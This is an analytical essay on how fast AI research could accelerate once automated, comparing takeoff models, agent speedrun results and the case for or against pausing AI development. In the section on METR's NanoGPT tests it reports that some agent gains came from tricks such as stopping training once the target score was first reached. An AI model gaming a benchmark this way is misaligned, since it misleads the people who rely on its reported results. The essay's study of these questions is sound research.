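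But some of those gains may be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, while AI could help produce much more data for post-training. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is another special case. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of the training compute, but it needed the original model to learn from. A gain like this therefore reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without necessarily extending the frontier.

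### An overhang on fixed hardware

Riché's model assumes that AI researchers can make the remaining software progress no matter how much computing hardware they have. If many improvements work well only at larger scales, some of that progress will have to wait until companies build more chips.

An extreme example in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows how compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, even to a million, has no effect until compute grows. In this example, automated researchers could make major algorithmic discoveries without accelerating capability growth.

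Reality is probably less extreme, and we can estimate the difference roughly from Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which a developer at 10^16 FLOP gained 1.3 of the 3.5 OOMs available at the frontier, or 37%. In the invented example for Riché's model, software began with 7 unused OOMs and contributed 21 OOMs a year to the opening speed. If only 37% of those unused OOMs were usable, software would contribute about 8 OOMs a year.

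The same figure can replace Forethought's adjustment for fixed hardware, which kept 9/16, or 56%, of the returns. The final estimate of r would then be 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow after the initial jump. However, Forethought may have adjusted too little for post-training. If software as a whole improves tenfold a year and pre-training only threefold, post-training should multiply r by about 2.1 rather than 1.45. With both changes, r is 1.1. Epoch AI likewise finds that faster software progress makes acceleration look more likely, that dependence on scale makes it look less likely, and that the net effect is unclear.

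The 37% probably understates what a leading company could use, because its computing power would stop growing at a very large scale instead of a tiny one. The company could still use any new algorithm that worked well at that scale, and would lose only the extra benefit that existing algorithms gain as training runs grow.

Researchers may also have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they would look for algorithms that need less. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic laboratories already do this to some extent, and automated researchers could do it far more intensively. On this view, progress depended on compute in the past because of what researchers chose to look for, which makes that dependence weak evidence of how much they could achieve with a fixed supply.

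Larger versions of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would show whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing, but not whether a determined search on fixed hardware could succeed. To test that, a company could give researchers and AI agents a constant compute budget for a year or more and see whether the gains stopped. The answer also matters outside takeoff models, because compute may stop growing for ordinary reasons such as local opposition to data centres. In the first three months of 2026, that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States.

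### How far software is from its limits

Forethought's estimate of the remaining room has two parts, the first of which compares AI with human learning. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP by the time they have grown up and learned a profession. If the first AI able to take over AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, people learn 4 orders of magnitude more efficiently. Forethought widens this to a range of 2 to 6.

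The second part adds ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in humans.

| Possible improvement | Low estimate (OOMs) | High estimate (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of the same size | 1 | 5 |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better teaching material | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Freedom from the physical constraints of a brain | 0.5 | 2 |
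| Combining the best of human variation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Better communication between copies | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 14 |

Forethought lowers the upper total to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

The largest item treats the brain like a language model. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10^9 in 30 years. Under the scaling laws for language models, the best ratio is about 20 pieces of data per parameter, which for the brain would mean two million times as much data as it receives. If the same laws applied to brains, a better balance between synapses and data would reduce the compute needed by about 4.5 OOMs. Forethought admits that brains may follow quite different laws. Most of the other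 ranges are guesses, and the gap to human learning also depends on a guess about how much compute is enough. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the central estimate of that gap would be 2 OOMs instead of 4.

The estimate is also far larger than any improvement people have achieved. Forethought acknowledges this objection, noting that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times as efficient in three years, and that Epoch AI has not found a much larger gain in training efficiency, measured this way, over any period. Cunningham and colleagues give a more recent figure of 700 times between 2019 and 2026, or 2.8 OOMs. Even the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 is only 4.3 OOMs, and it includes gains that depended on growing compute.

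The objection doesn't show that the limits are close, because human researchers may have explored only a small part of what is possible. Eth and Davidson argue that people are probably just the first species intelligent enough to do science, so there is no reason to expect the limits to lie slightly above human level. Their argument supports some room for improvement, but it doesn't favor 11 OOMs over 3. With 3 OOMs, the run that starts at r = 2.4 would peak at about 24 times the recent software pace instead of 437.

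No single experiment could measure how far software is from its limit, because nobody has come close to it. The best available sign would be a fall in r as software improves. If r declines linearly to zero over 11 orders of magnitude of progress, it should fall by about a quarter after the first 3. Existing estimates are much too imprecise to detect that decline, since the top of the 90% interval for computer vision is about three times the bottom.

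## How suddenly would automated research speed things up?

The maximum speed also depends on how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over. In Forethought's model, doubling this initial speed-up, f, doubles the maximum speed, regardless of the returns to research or how much room for improvement remains. The model assumes that the whole speed-up arrives on the day AI replaces the last human researcher. AI will more likely take over research task by task, so part of the speed-up would come earlier.

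How much comes earlier depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. Forethought's AI supplies 900 times as much thinking as the people it replaces. Suppose it already works that fast on a share x of the tasks, while people do the others at their usual speed and every project needs all of them. Amdahl's law, a rule computer engineers use for programs that speed up only in part, then multiplies research labour by

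1/((1 − x) + x/900).

Raising this to the power 0.3, Forethought's median for the gain from extra labour, gives the effect on software progress.

| Share of tasks AI does | Research labour (multiple of today's) | Pace of software progress (multiple of today's) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 90 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 470 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 900 | 7.7 |

Automating 90% of the tasks only doubles the speed of software progress, and automating the last 10% almost quadruples it again. If AI masters those last tasks within a month, the result looks very much like the jump in the threshold model. If it takes five years, the same gain arrives so slowly that much of the room for improvement may be used up before AI masters them all.

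### Where the range of 2 to 32 comes from

Forethought chose its range for f, which has a median of 8, after comparing several estimates.

| Method | Estimated speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total gain | 10 times |
| Asking them about each source of gain separately | 28 times |
| Asking researchers how much a shortage of compute would slow them | 21 times |
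| *AI 2027*'s list of specific gains, for a superhuman coder | 5 times |
| A simple economic model | 15 times |

The five researchers gave answers between 2 and 20 for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubles this because it assumes that software accounts for half of all progress. When the same people estimated the benefits of fewer bugs, smaller experiments and so on separately, the geometric mean rose to 14. The large difference between the two results suggests that both are rough guesses.

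The third method comes from interviews for *AI 2027*. The researchers interviewed thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Forethought's median exponents predict a 50% slowdown, which is close to the interview estimate. The forecasters needed several further assumptions to get from the interview estimate to the figure of 21.

The economic model splits the 900-fold increase in labour into 30 times as many researchers and 30 times faster thinking. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, because many of them duplicate each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no such duplication, so it speeds up progress more, by a factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5. Together, the two make progress about 15 times as fast. Forethought's simulation doesn't make this distinction once the takeoff is under way. Treating the whole 900-fold increase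 as extra parallel labour gives the 7.7 in the table above, which is very close to the median Forethought eventually chose.

### The easy gains may already be gone

Forethought set its range lower than most of these estimates because AI systems that fall short of full automation will already have sped up research. In its example, weaker systems have already made software progress 10 times as fast when an AI arrives that would make it 30 times as fast, so the new AI only triples the pace.

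Those weaker systems would also find the easiest improvements, leaving later systems with harder problems and less room to improve. Forethought's estimate of the returns to research, r, already allows for 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress before the takeoff. Suppose partly automated research uses up another 2 of the 11 OOMs that remain. If r declines in a straight line, as Forethought assumes, a starting r of 1.2 falls to just under 1, and progress no longer accelerates after full automation. The peak pace of software progress drops from 10.5 times the recent pace to 8 times. A starting r of 2.4 falls to about 1.96, and the peak drops from 437 times the recent pace to about 72 times.

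The objection matters enormously for the most extreme takeoffs but hardly at all for those that would have been mild anyway. It holds only if partial automation lasts long enough to produce those 2 orders of magnitude, which would take about four years at the recent pace of software progress, or two years at twice that pace.

### A gradual version of Forethought's model

Forethought tests a variant in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. It begins by adding 10% to the usual pace of software progress and then rises in a straight line to the final value of f. One might expect a gentler takeoff, but the opposite happened:

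| Progress at the recent pace | Main model | Gradual variant |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

Forethought attributes this to the variant's more favourable inputs. The variant starts from today's AI, so the effective limits are further away (14 OOMs in the middle case) and r, which hasn't yet fallen, has a median of 1.7. Isolating the effect of gradualness requires keeping the inputs the same. The last two rows below are rough calculations using Forethought's rules and a final f of 8.

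| Version | Starting r | Room (OOMs) | Peak (multiple of recent software pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, main inputs | 1.2 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Threshold, variant's inputs | 1.7 | 14 | 81 |
| Gradual, variant's inputs | 1.7 | 14 | 33 |

Spreading the speed-up over five years lowers the peak by about 60% if the inputs are the same. But the change of inputs raises the peak almost eightfold, so the peak is higher overall.

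The gradual run peaks after only 19 months, when AI's direct boost is a factor of 3.3 and still rising towards 8. This looks too early, because the variant's formula makes research labour grow in proportion to software from the first doubling, as if AI already did all the research, when AI adds only 10% to the pace at that point. A more realistic version would strengthen the feedback as automation advanced.

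### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa does this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. He wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's successor to the calculations behind *AI 2027*, which has 33 parameters. His has eight. Let S be software efficiency, C compute, L the number of human researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI can do (not Forethought's speed-up). Then

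dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so labour counts double once AI can do half of all tasks. AI does its own share so quickly that it never causes a delay. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation responds to better AI. In the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it.

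Most of the inputs are educated guesses:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Growth of compute | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slowing |
| Growth of human research staff | Doubling yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |
| α + ζ (total returns to labour and compute) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of that total | 12–35% |
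| β (how fast improvements get harder) | 0.3–1 |

In the median simulation, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research in the second half of 2032. In most simulations, software in 2035 is a thousand to ten million times as efficient as in 2026, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date when AI reaches 99% is most sensitive to β and v.

Over nine years, those totals amount to only 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs of software progress a year. Kwa's starting pace of five times a year is already 0.7 OOMs. In a rough run with inputs from the middle of his ranges, research output grows about 550-fold by 2035, but improvements become about 1,000 times as hard to find. As a result, software progress is fastest at the start, at 0.7 OOMs a year, and slows to about 0.4, even though AI takes over 99% of the work along the way.

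Within Kwa's ranges, better software by itself never speeds progress up, so any acceleration has to come from growth in staff and chips. Close to full automation, the human share of the work shrinks in proportion to (C × S)^−v, so doubling the software multiplies research output by 2^(vα), but it also makes the next improvement 2^β times as hard. The highest value of vα is 0.23 and the lowest β is 0.3, so the added difficulty always outweighs the added output. Even with every input at its most favourable, software progress peaks at roughly 5 OOMs a year, in 2029, when growth in staff and chips starts to slow.

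The gradual path only partly explains this low peak. If AI took over the research completely, so that labour doubled with every doubling of software, Kwa's middle values would give an r of about 0.3. Doubling r to count gains in capability, as Forethought does, would still leave it well below 1. Kwa differs from Forethought mainly in expecting improvements to get harder faster and in giving labour less weight relative to compute.

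Kwa deliberately chose several conservative assumptions, and he says the model forecasts when automation will arrive, not how fast the takeoff will be afterwards. The model does not separately represent research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. If superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient, progress could be much faster than the model predicts. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model. It is good evidence that near-complete automation is compatible with steady progress, but weak evidence that progress would stay steady.

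### What companies and researchers report

The 2026 data come from early in the automation curve, where both kinds of model predict modest gains. In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, every category of research activity that OpenAI tracks has increased since the start of the year.

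OpenAI also counts 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Even if an agent's workday were as valuable as a person's, total research labour would be about four times as large, which would make software progress only 1.5 times as fast under Forethought's exponents.

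Claude writes about 80% of the code at Anthropic, and people now can't review it as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this bottleneck as a case of Amdahl's law. The amount of code merged per engineer has grown about eightfold since 2024, but research may not have sped up as much. In an earlier survey of 18 Anthropic employees, only four thought that Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it.

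The most careful self-reports come from a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026). METR asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI may do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times that Cunningham and colleagues took from this survey are gains in value, and they vary with the wording of the question. The median reported gain in speed was threefold.

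With the same wording for each date, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. In Kwa's model, a gain of 2 means that AI does half the tasks. The rise from 2025 to 2026 fits within his range for v. The rise forecast for 2026 to 2027 is below that range, since even his slowest setting would take a gain of 2 to about 2.8. Either the respondents are too cautious about the future or they overestimated how much AI had already helped them.

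Some evidence supports the second explanation. In METR's early-2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

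Controlled experiments would avoid these biases, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) describes selection problems in its own experiment on developers and suggests shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, to get participants to comply.

Forecasters consider a large acceleration possible but unlikely in the next few years. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. If compute itself kept growing as before, software would have to progress about five times as fast to reach that rate.

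### What agents achieve on their own

Tests of AI agents avoid the problem of self-assessment. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train the small model NanoGPT as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR (2026) used this competition to measure an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget below which spending on the agent yields more improvement than spending the same amount on human labour.

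METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors reported about 14 hours of work for each 1% gain in training speed, and an AI judge's estimates for the other records were similar. METR settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

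| Model | Gain that survived retesting | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |

These gains equal one or two human contributions, in a project that has taken about $250,000 worth of human work. The competition's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data are loaded but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

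The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. At $1,000 per 1%, both fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The gains are small and don't depend on that price. But METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better. Experiments also made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs.

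To explain why the agents' progress levelled off, METR uses a model in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second time it looks for improvements it has already found. Agents had also contributed to the record METR started from, so some of the easy gains were already gone. Forethought expects the same thing to happen on a much larger scale.

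AI agents might not be severely limited by finding only simple improvements. METR (2026) classified 77 NanoGPT records that cut training time 31-fold. Simple and moderately difficult ideas account for a factor of about 21, and deep ones for only 1.5. The four records credited partly to AI agents all used simple or moderately difficult ideas, but so did many recent human records. One agent found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. But many of the early simple gains came from applying techniques that researchers elsewhere had invented, so this classification understates the role of deep ideas.

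Newer models do better on at least one version of the task. On a track run by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents try to reach a target in the fewest training steps, and may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model during training), the training schedule and a few other settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. It took two agents about 10,000 runs to get there. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in its first 24 hours and 2,726 over nearly nine days, while Opus 4.8's best result was 3,018.

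This is the kind of tuning of settings that agents are good at, so it doesn't contradict METR's result. But it suggests that the point where agents level off moves quickly from one model generation to the next. None of these tests measures the speed of AI research as a whole, and NanoGPT is far smaller than a leading model.

### When one component holds back the rest

An example from Cunningham and colleagues shows why the growth spurts they expect would stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

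1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Let both start at 1, so that each process uses half the compute and A is 0.5. Then let AI improve only the second.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Total gain | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Improving one component a hundredfold almost doubles overall efficiency. If the second component, A₂, improves steadily at 2 OOMs a year, overall efficiency initially grows at 1 OOM a year. Its growth rate is less than 0.2 OOMs a year after six months and 0.02 after a year. Tracking only A₂ would miss this slowdown.

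The stall also weakens the feedback, because AI becomes more capable only as overall efficiency rises. Once A levels off, the AI improving A₂ stops getting better too. Some components also have limited room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no discovery can make it more than twice as fast.

Suppose AI later learns to improve the first component as well and raises it a hundredfold. Overall efficiency then rises from 0.99 to 50. The first hundredfold improvement added only 0.3 OOMs, but this one adds 1.7 because the other component no longer limits overall efficiency. If AI makes both improvements at the same speed, overall efficiency will grow much faster during the second. Automating the last tasks in the automation table has such a large effect for the same reason.

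Research can speed up suddenly even if AI itself improves gradually, but only if the last bottleneck eases quickly after progress has accumulated elsewhere. If the bottleneck instead eases a little every year, research speeds up gradually with it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models cheaper to run or getting more out of an existing model. New architectures take many, because a test may need a large training run. If so, the first spurts of progress would come from making models cheaper to run and improving existing ones, and the last bottleneck would be architecture research, which also needs the most compute.

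### Narrow and broad capability

The same unevenness applies to what AI can do outside research. Cunningham and colleagues define narrow capability as skill at improving algorithms. Only this capability feeds back into AI research, so it could accelerate while AI made little progress at broader tasks such as running a business or negotiating a contract. In practice, AI would probably improve faster at tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, than at other tasks.

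Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a total elasticity of 1.2, so that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^0.2 = 1.15. Suppose also that each doubling multiplies the share of a gain that carries over to broad capability by 2^−0.5 = 0.71. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate of broad capability by 1.15 × 0.71 = 0.81, so broad capability improves more and more slowly even though algorithmic progress accelerates.

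According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad capability accelerates only if the elasticities of the research loop and the carry-over add up to more than 1. Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Their best guess from the available data is that the carry-over has been roughly constant, because benchmark scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so they may not show the difference.

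The carry-over from narrow gains to other abilities could also rise suddenly. An AI that excelled only at optimizing algorithms might discover a method that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while in use. Such a method could extend the earlier gains to many abilities at once.

A single number for capability merges narrow and broad gains. For example, narrow capability might gain the equivalent of 3 OOMs in one month while broad capability hardly moves. Six months later, a new learning method might give broad capability the equivalent of 2 OOMs in a month. A model that tracks algorithmic efficiency would put the peak in the first month, at 36 OOMs a year. For anyone worried about AI that can deceive people, acquire resources or run organisations without them, the later peak of 24 OOMs a year may be more dangerous.

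## Would pausing or investing more raise the peak?

Developers' choices before a takeoff affect its speed, because they determine how much easy software progress is left and how many chips the first automated researchers have. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, Riché concludes from this that pausing software research could raise the maximum speed, as could investing more money early.

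### How a pause could backfire

Takeoff in Riché's model begins at a fixed level of capability, so if software has progressed less by then, spending or hardware must make up the difference. This leaves a larger software overhang, and often larger computers to run AI researchers on.

Early investment leads to this point by bringing takeoff forward, before software has caught up, while a pause on software research leads to it by delaying takeoff until spending and hardware have made up for the missing software progress.

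In the invented example from earlier, the pools for spending, hardware and software hold 4, 6 and 14 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and takeoff begins once developers have used up 12 of the 24. AI then uses up what remains at rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 3 a year. The table shows what happens if a policy shifts 1 OOM between spending and software. The dates are based on software gaining half an OOM a year and physical compute about 0.65, roughly the recent pace.

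| What developers do before takeoff | Date of takeoff | Unused spending / hardware / software (OOMs) | Opening speed, same number of AI researchers (OOMs a year) | Opening speed, more researchers on larger computers (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | No change | 2 / 3 / 7 | 23 | 23 |
| Invest more, early | 2 years earlier | 1 / 3 / 8 | 26 | 45 |
| Pause software research | 1.5 years later | 1 / 3 / 8 | 26 | 45 |
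| Cap the size of computers | 2 years later | 3 / 3 / 6 | 21 | 13 |
| Stop all progress for a year | 1 year later | 2 / 3 / 7 | 23 | 23 |

The last column follows Riché's fourth-root rule, under which a computer ten times as large gets 1.8 times as much research done.

Early investment and a software pause produce the same peak, but their takeoffs are three and a half years apart. Riché says the lost time also matters, but that he didn't model it. For anyone who values time to prepare, early investment is worse than carrying on as usual because it raises the peak and brings takeoff sooner. A software pause also raises the peak, but it delays takeoff.

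Whether a pause backfires also depends on what it stops. A cap on computers lowers the peak, while stopping everything only delays it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts many things as slowing down, including a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards safer work, and a halt to some kinds of work until developers can show that the work is safe. Riché's warning applies only to slowdowns that hold software back more than spending and hardware.

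### When spending reaches its maximum anyway

If timelines are long, Riché expects companies to be spending as much as they can by the time takeoff begins, whatever they do now. Investing more early would therefore not change the overhangs or the number of AI researchers at takeoff, so the peak would stay the same. It would let people study more capable models for longer.

Investing more leaves the peak speed unchanged only if the extra money doesn't shift the balance between hardware and software research. If the money speeds up both equally, takeoff comes sooner but peaks at the same speed. If it speeds up neither, the date of takeoff doesn't change either.

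Long timelines don't make the peak low, however. Suppose companies in the example use up all 4 OOMs of spending before takeoff, and hardware and software supply the other 8 in proportion to their size. Then 8.4 OOMs of software remain, and the opening speed is 27 OOMs a year, or 81 if the larger computers run more researchers. This is why Riché thinks earlier takeoffs could be gentler, even though spending more to bring takeoff forward would make it faster. Shortening the timeline lowers the peak only if the progress comes from software and doesn't let developers run more AI researchers.

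### Open models and expensive researchers

Riché infers that a strong open-source community might reduce the danger. Most open-source developers can't afford huge training runs or design their own chips, so they work on software. If their discoveries use up some of the software overhang before takeoff, the peak falls.

This works only if leading companies reach the threshold with the community's methods instead of adding those methods to ever larger training runs. It also depends on what the methods improve. The low speed of 13 in the table assumes that a gain in software efficiency shrinks the model and its training data equally. But open-source developers have few chips, so they have a strong reason to reduce the compute needed to run models. If the whole gain went into reducing that compute, a computer a tenth as large could still run as many AI researchers as before, and the opening speed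 would be 21, barely below the usual 23.

Riché also infers that some capability research could make the world safer, especially work on scaffolding, because the first AIs able to do research would then be expensive and few. He admits that developers will do some of this work anyway, and that his advice fails if software research is already so crowded and well paid that extra effort hardly changes it. Both caveats look stronger now than in 2023. Reasoning models already use extra computation to get better answers, and companies sell them because customers want those answers. Speeding up this work for safety's sake would probably change the date of takeoff more than its shape.

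### Whether the trade-off holds

The argument applies to a gradual takeoff as well as to one with a sudden threshold. At any given level of effective compute, less efficient software means more physical compute, so the trade-off exists throughout.

This requires that compute can substitute for better software in making AI good at research. If automating research depends on a discovery, such as how to make AI keep learning while in use, no number of chips can replace it, and a software pause would delay takeoff for as long as the pause lasted. More chips could also lower the level of software needed to start a takeoff. They allow more experiments, so a weaker AI might be enough, which would leave even more software progress still to come.

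With the same number of researchers, moving 1 OOM from the spending pool to the software pool raises the opening speed by the difference between their consumption rates, 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 OOMs a year. So a larger software overhang raises the opening speed whenever AI can use up software improvements faster than companies can raise spending. If a shortage of compute for experiments cut the software rate to 0.3, moving that OOM would lower the opening speed instead, but only from 4.4 to 4.3.

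Forethought's model supports the same part of the claim. Suppose takeoff begins with 12 OOMs of software progress left instead of 11, and returns to research are higher because they have fallen less. If returns would have started at 1.2 with 11 OOMs left, the earlier formula implies that the peak rises from 10.5 to about 15 times the recent pace of software progress. If they would have started at 2.4, it rises from 437 to about 1,190 times that pace. A delay in software research could therefore raise the peak substantially in takeoffs that would already be the fastest.

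The extra researchers are a weaker part of the argument. Riché assumes that they run on the computer that trained them. But AI companies also own large numbers of chips for serving customers and could use many of them for research instead. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million researchers, based on the company's total token output.

This strengthens the reader's objection that the spending overhang grows with chip production, so investing early leaves it less time to grow. The correction hardly changes the peak in Riché's own formula.

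But suppose AI researchers can run on all the world's chips, and that the number of chips doubles every two years. Early investment brings takeoff forward by two years, so there are half as many chips. The software is also less efficient, so each researcher needs about 3.2 times as much compute. Only 16% as many researchers can run, and under Riché's square-root rule they do 40% as much work. The opening speed is about 11 OOMs a year, compared with 23 if developers carry on as usual. A software pause gives about 19, because the additional chips don't fully offset the extra compute each researcher needs.

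So the peak's rise from 24 to 52 OOMs a year in Riché's main comparison depends on confining AI researchers to the training computer. If they can use other chips, the peak could easily fall instead.

### Chips and algorithms during a pause

A pause on training creates a stock of unused chips only if companies keep buying them. If compute grew 4.5-fold during a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 4.5 times as large as the last one before the pause, a jump of 0.65 OOMs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs would increase this compute overhang.

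How many chips companies would buy during a pause depends on how long they expect it to last. They buy chips because they expect better AI to earn money, and AI progress is a large part of why chip production has grown so fast. A long, credible pause would weaken that incentive, but a short or unexpected one would not, and data centres already under construction would still open. The overhang argument is therefore most convincing against brief pauses, which also gain the least time.

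Governments could also limit chips directly. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives those who want restraint considerable leverage. A reader of the essay on OpenAI's strategy thought countries could coordinate on hardware more easily than on software, because chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

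A cap on compute has the opposite weakness, since software may not keep improving under it. If software advanced at 37% of its usual rate, the share that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply for a tiny fixed scale, the extra OOM of software in the table would take more than five years instead of two. The cap would gain more time, but some algorithms that help only on larger computers would remain unused. If regulators lifted the cap all at once, developers could use those algorithms and the new chips together.

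A cap also encourages researchers to look for ways round it, such as algorithms that need less compute or methods that split one large training run into several small ones. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* acknowledges that changes in training data, algorithms or the way people run a model can greatly improve its performance. The campaign group still proposes a threshold for model size, partly to avoid defining "narrow" AI. Software progress would make such a threshold less effective at preventing takeoff, but by Riché's reasoning it would also leave less software progress to be made during the takeoff.

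### The 2023 debate on a pause

The policy debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on technology risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter didn't ask them to stop research into algorithms, so in Riché's model such a pause resembles the cap on computers more than the software pause, as long as companies don't stockpile chips to use when it ends.

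Sam Altman of OpenAI had by then described short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest combination, partly because less of a compute overhang would have built up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, suggesting that a leading company might be wise to use up the available compute overhang early. Riché agrees that overhangs are dangerous but reaches the opposite conclusion about spending, because using up the compute overhang preserves the software overhang. The essay's other argument for moving early, which Riché's model does not cover, is that coordination was easier while there were only a few leading companies, all Western and mostly willing to talk about the risks.

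Much of the opposition to a pause had little to do with takeoff speed. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) doubted that the world could establish a pause that achieved its advocates' aims, and thought the powers needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. One reader questioned whether governments that call AI an essential strategic technology would accept a pause before anyone had clear evidence of the danger.

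The main argument for pausing is that it would give safety researchers time to study existing systems and governments time to build the institutions they would need later. Gan's model allows a rough comparison of this benefit with the harm of a higher peak. At Gan's rate, 18 months of ordinary safety research removes 79% of later hazard. The software pause in the table causes a delay of about that length and, on Riché's assumptions, raises the opening speed by a factor of 1.9.

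| How risk responds to speed | Risk after the software pause, compared with no pause |
|---|---|
| Unaffected by speed | 21% |
| Proportional to speed | 40% |
| Grows with the square of speed | 77% |
| Grows with the cube of speed | 147% |

On these figures, the pause does harm only if risk rises very steeply with speed. But if safety research is half as useful for later systems as Gan assumes, 18 months of it removes only 54% of the hazard, and the pause does harm even if risk grows with the square of speed. The table can't settle the debate, but it shows that two people could accept Riché's model completely and still disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether today's safety research will carry over to later systems.

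### Stopping before takeoff or slowing down during it

Safety researchers learn more from more advanced AI, so some people wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous. A country or company two years ahead of its rivals could pause for slightly less than two years and still stay ahead. But it is hard to tell in advance when AI will become dangerous, especially if takeoff is about to make progress much faster.

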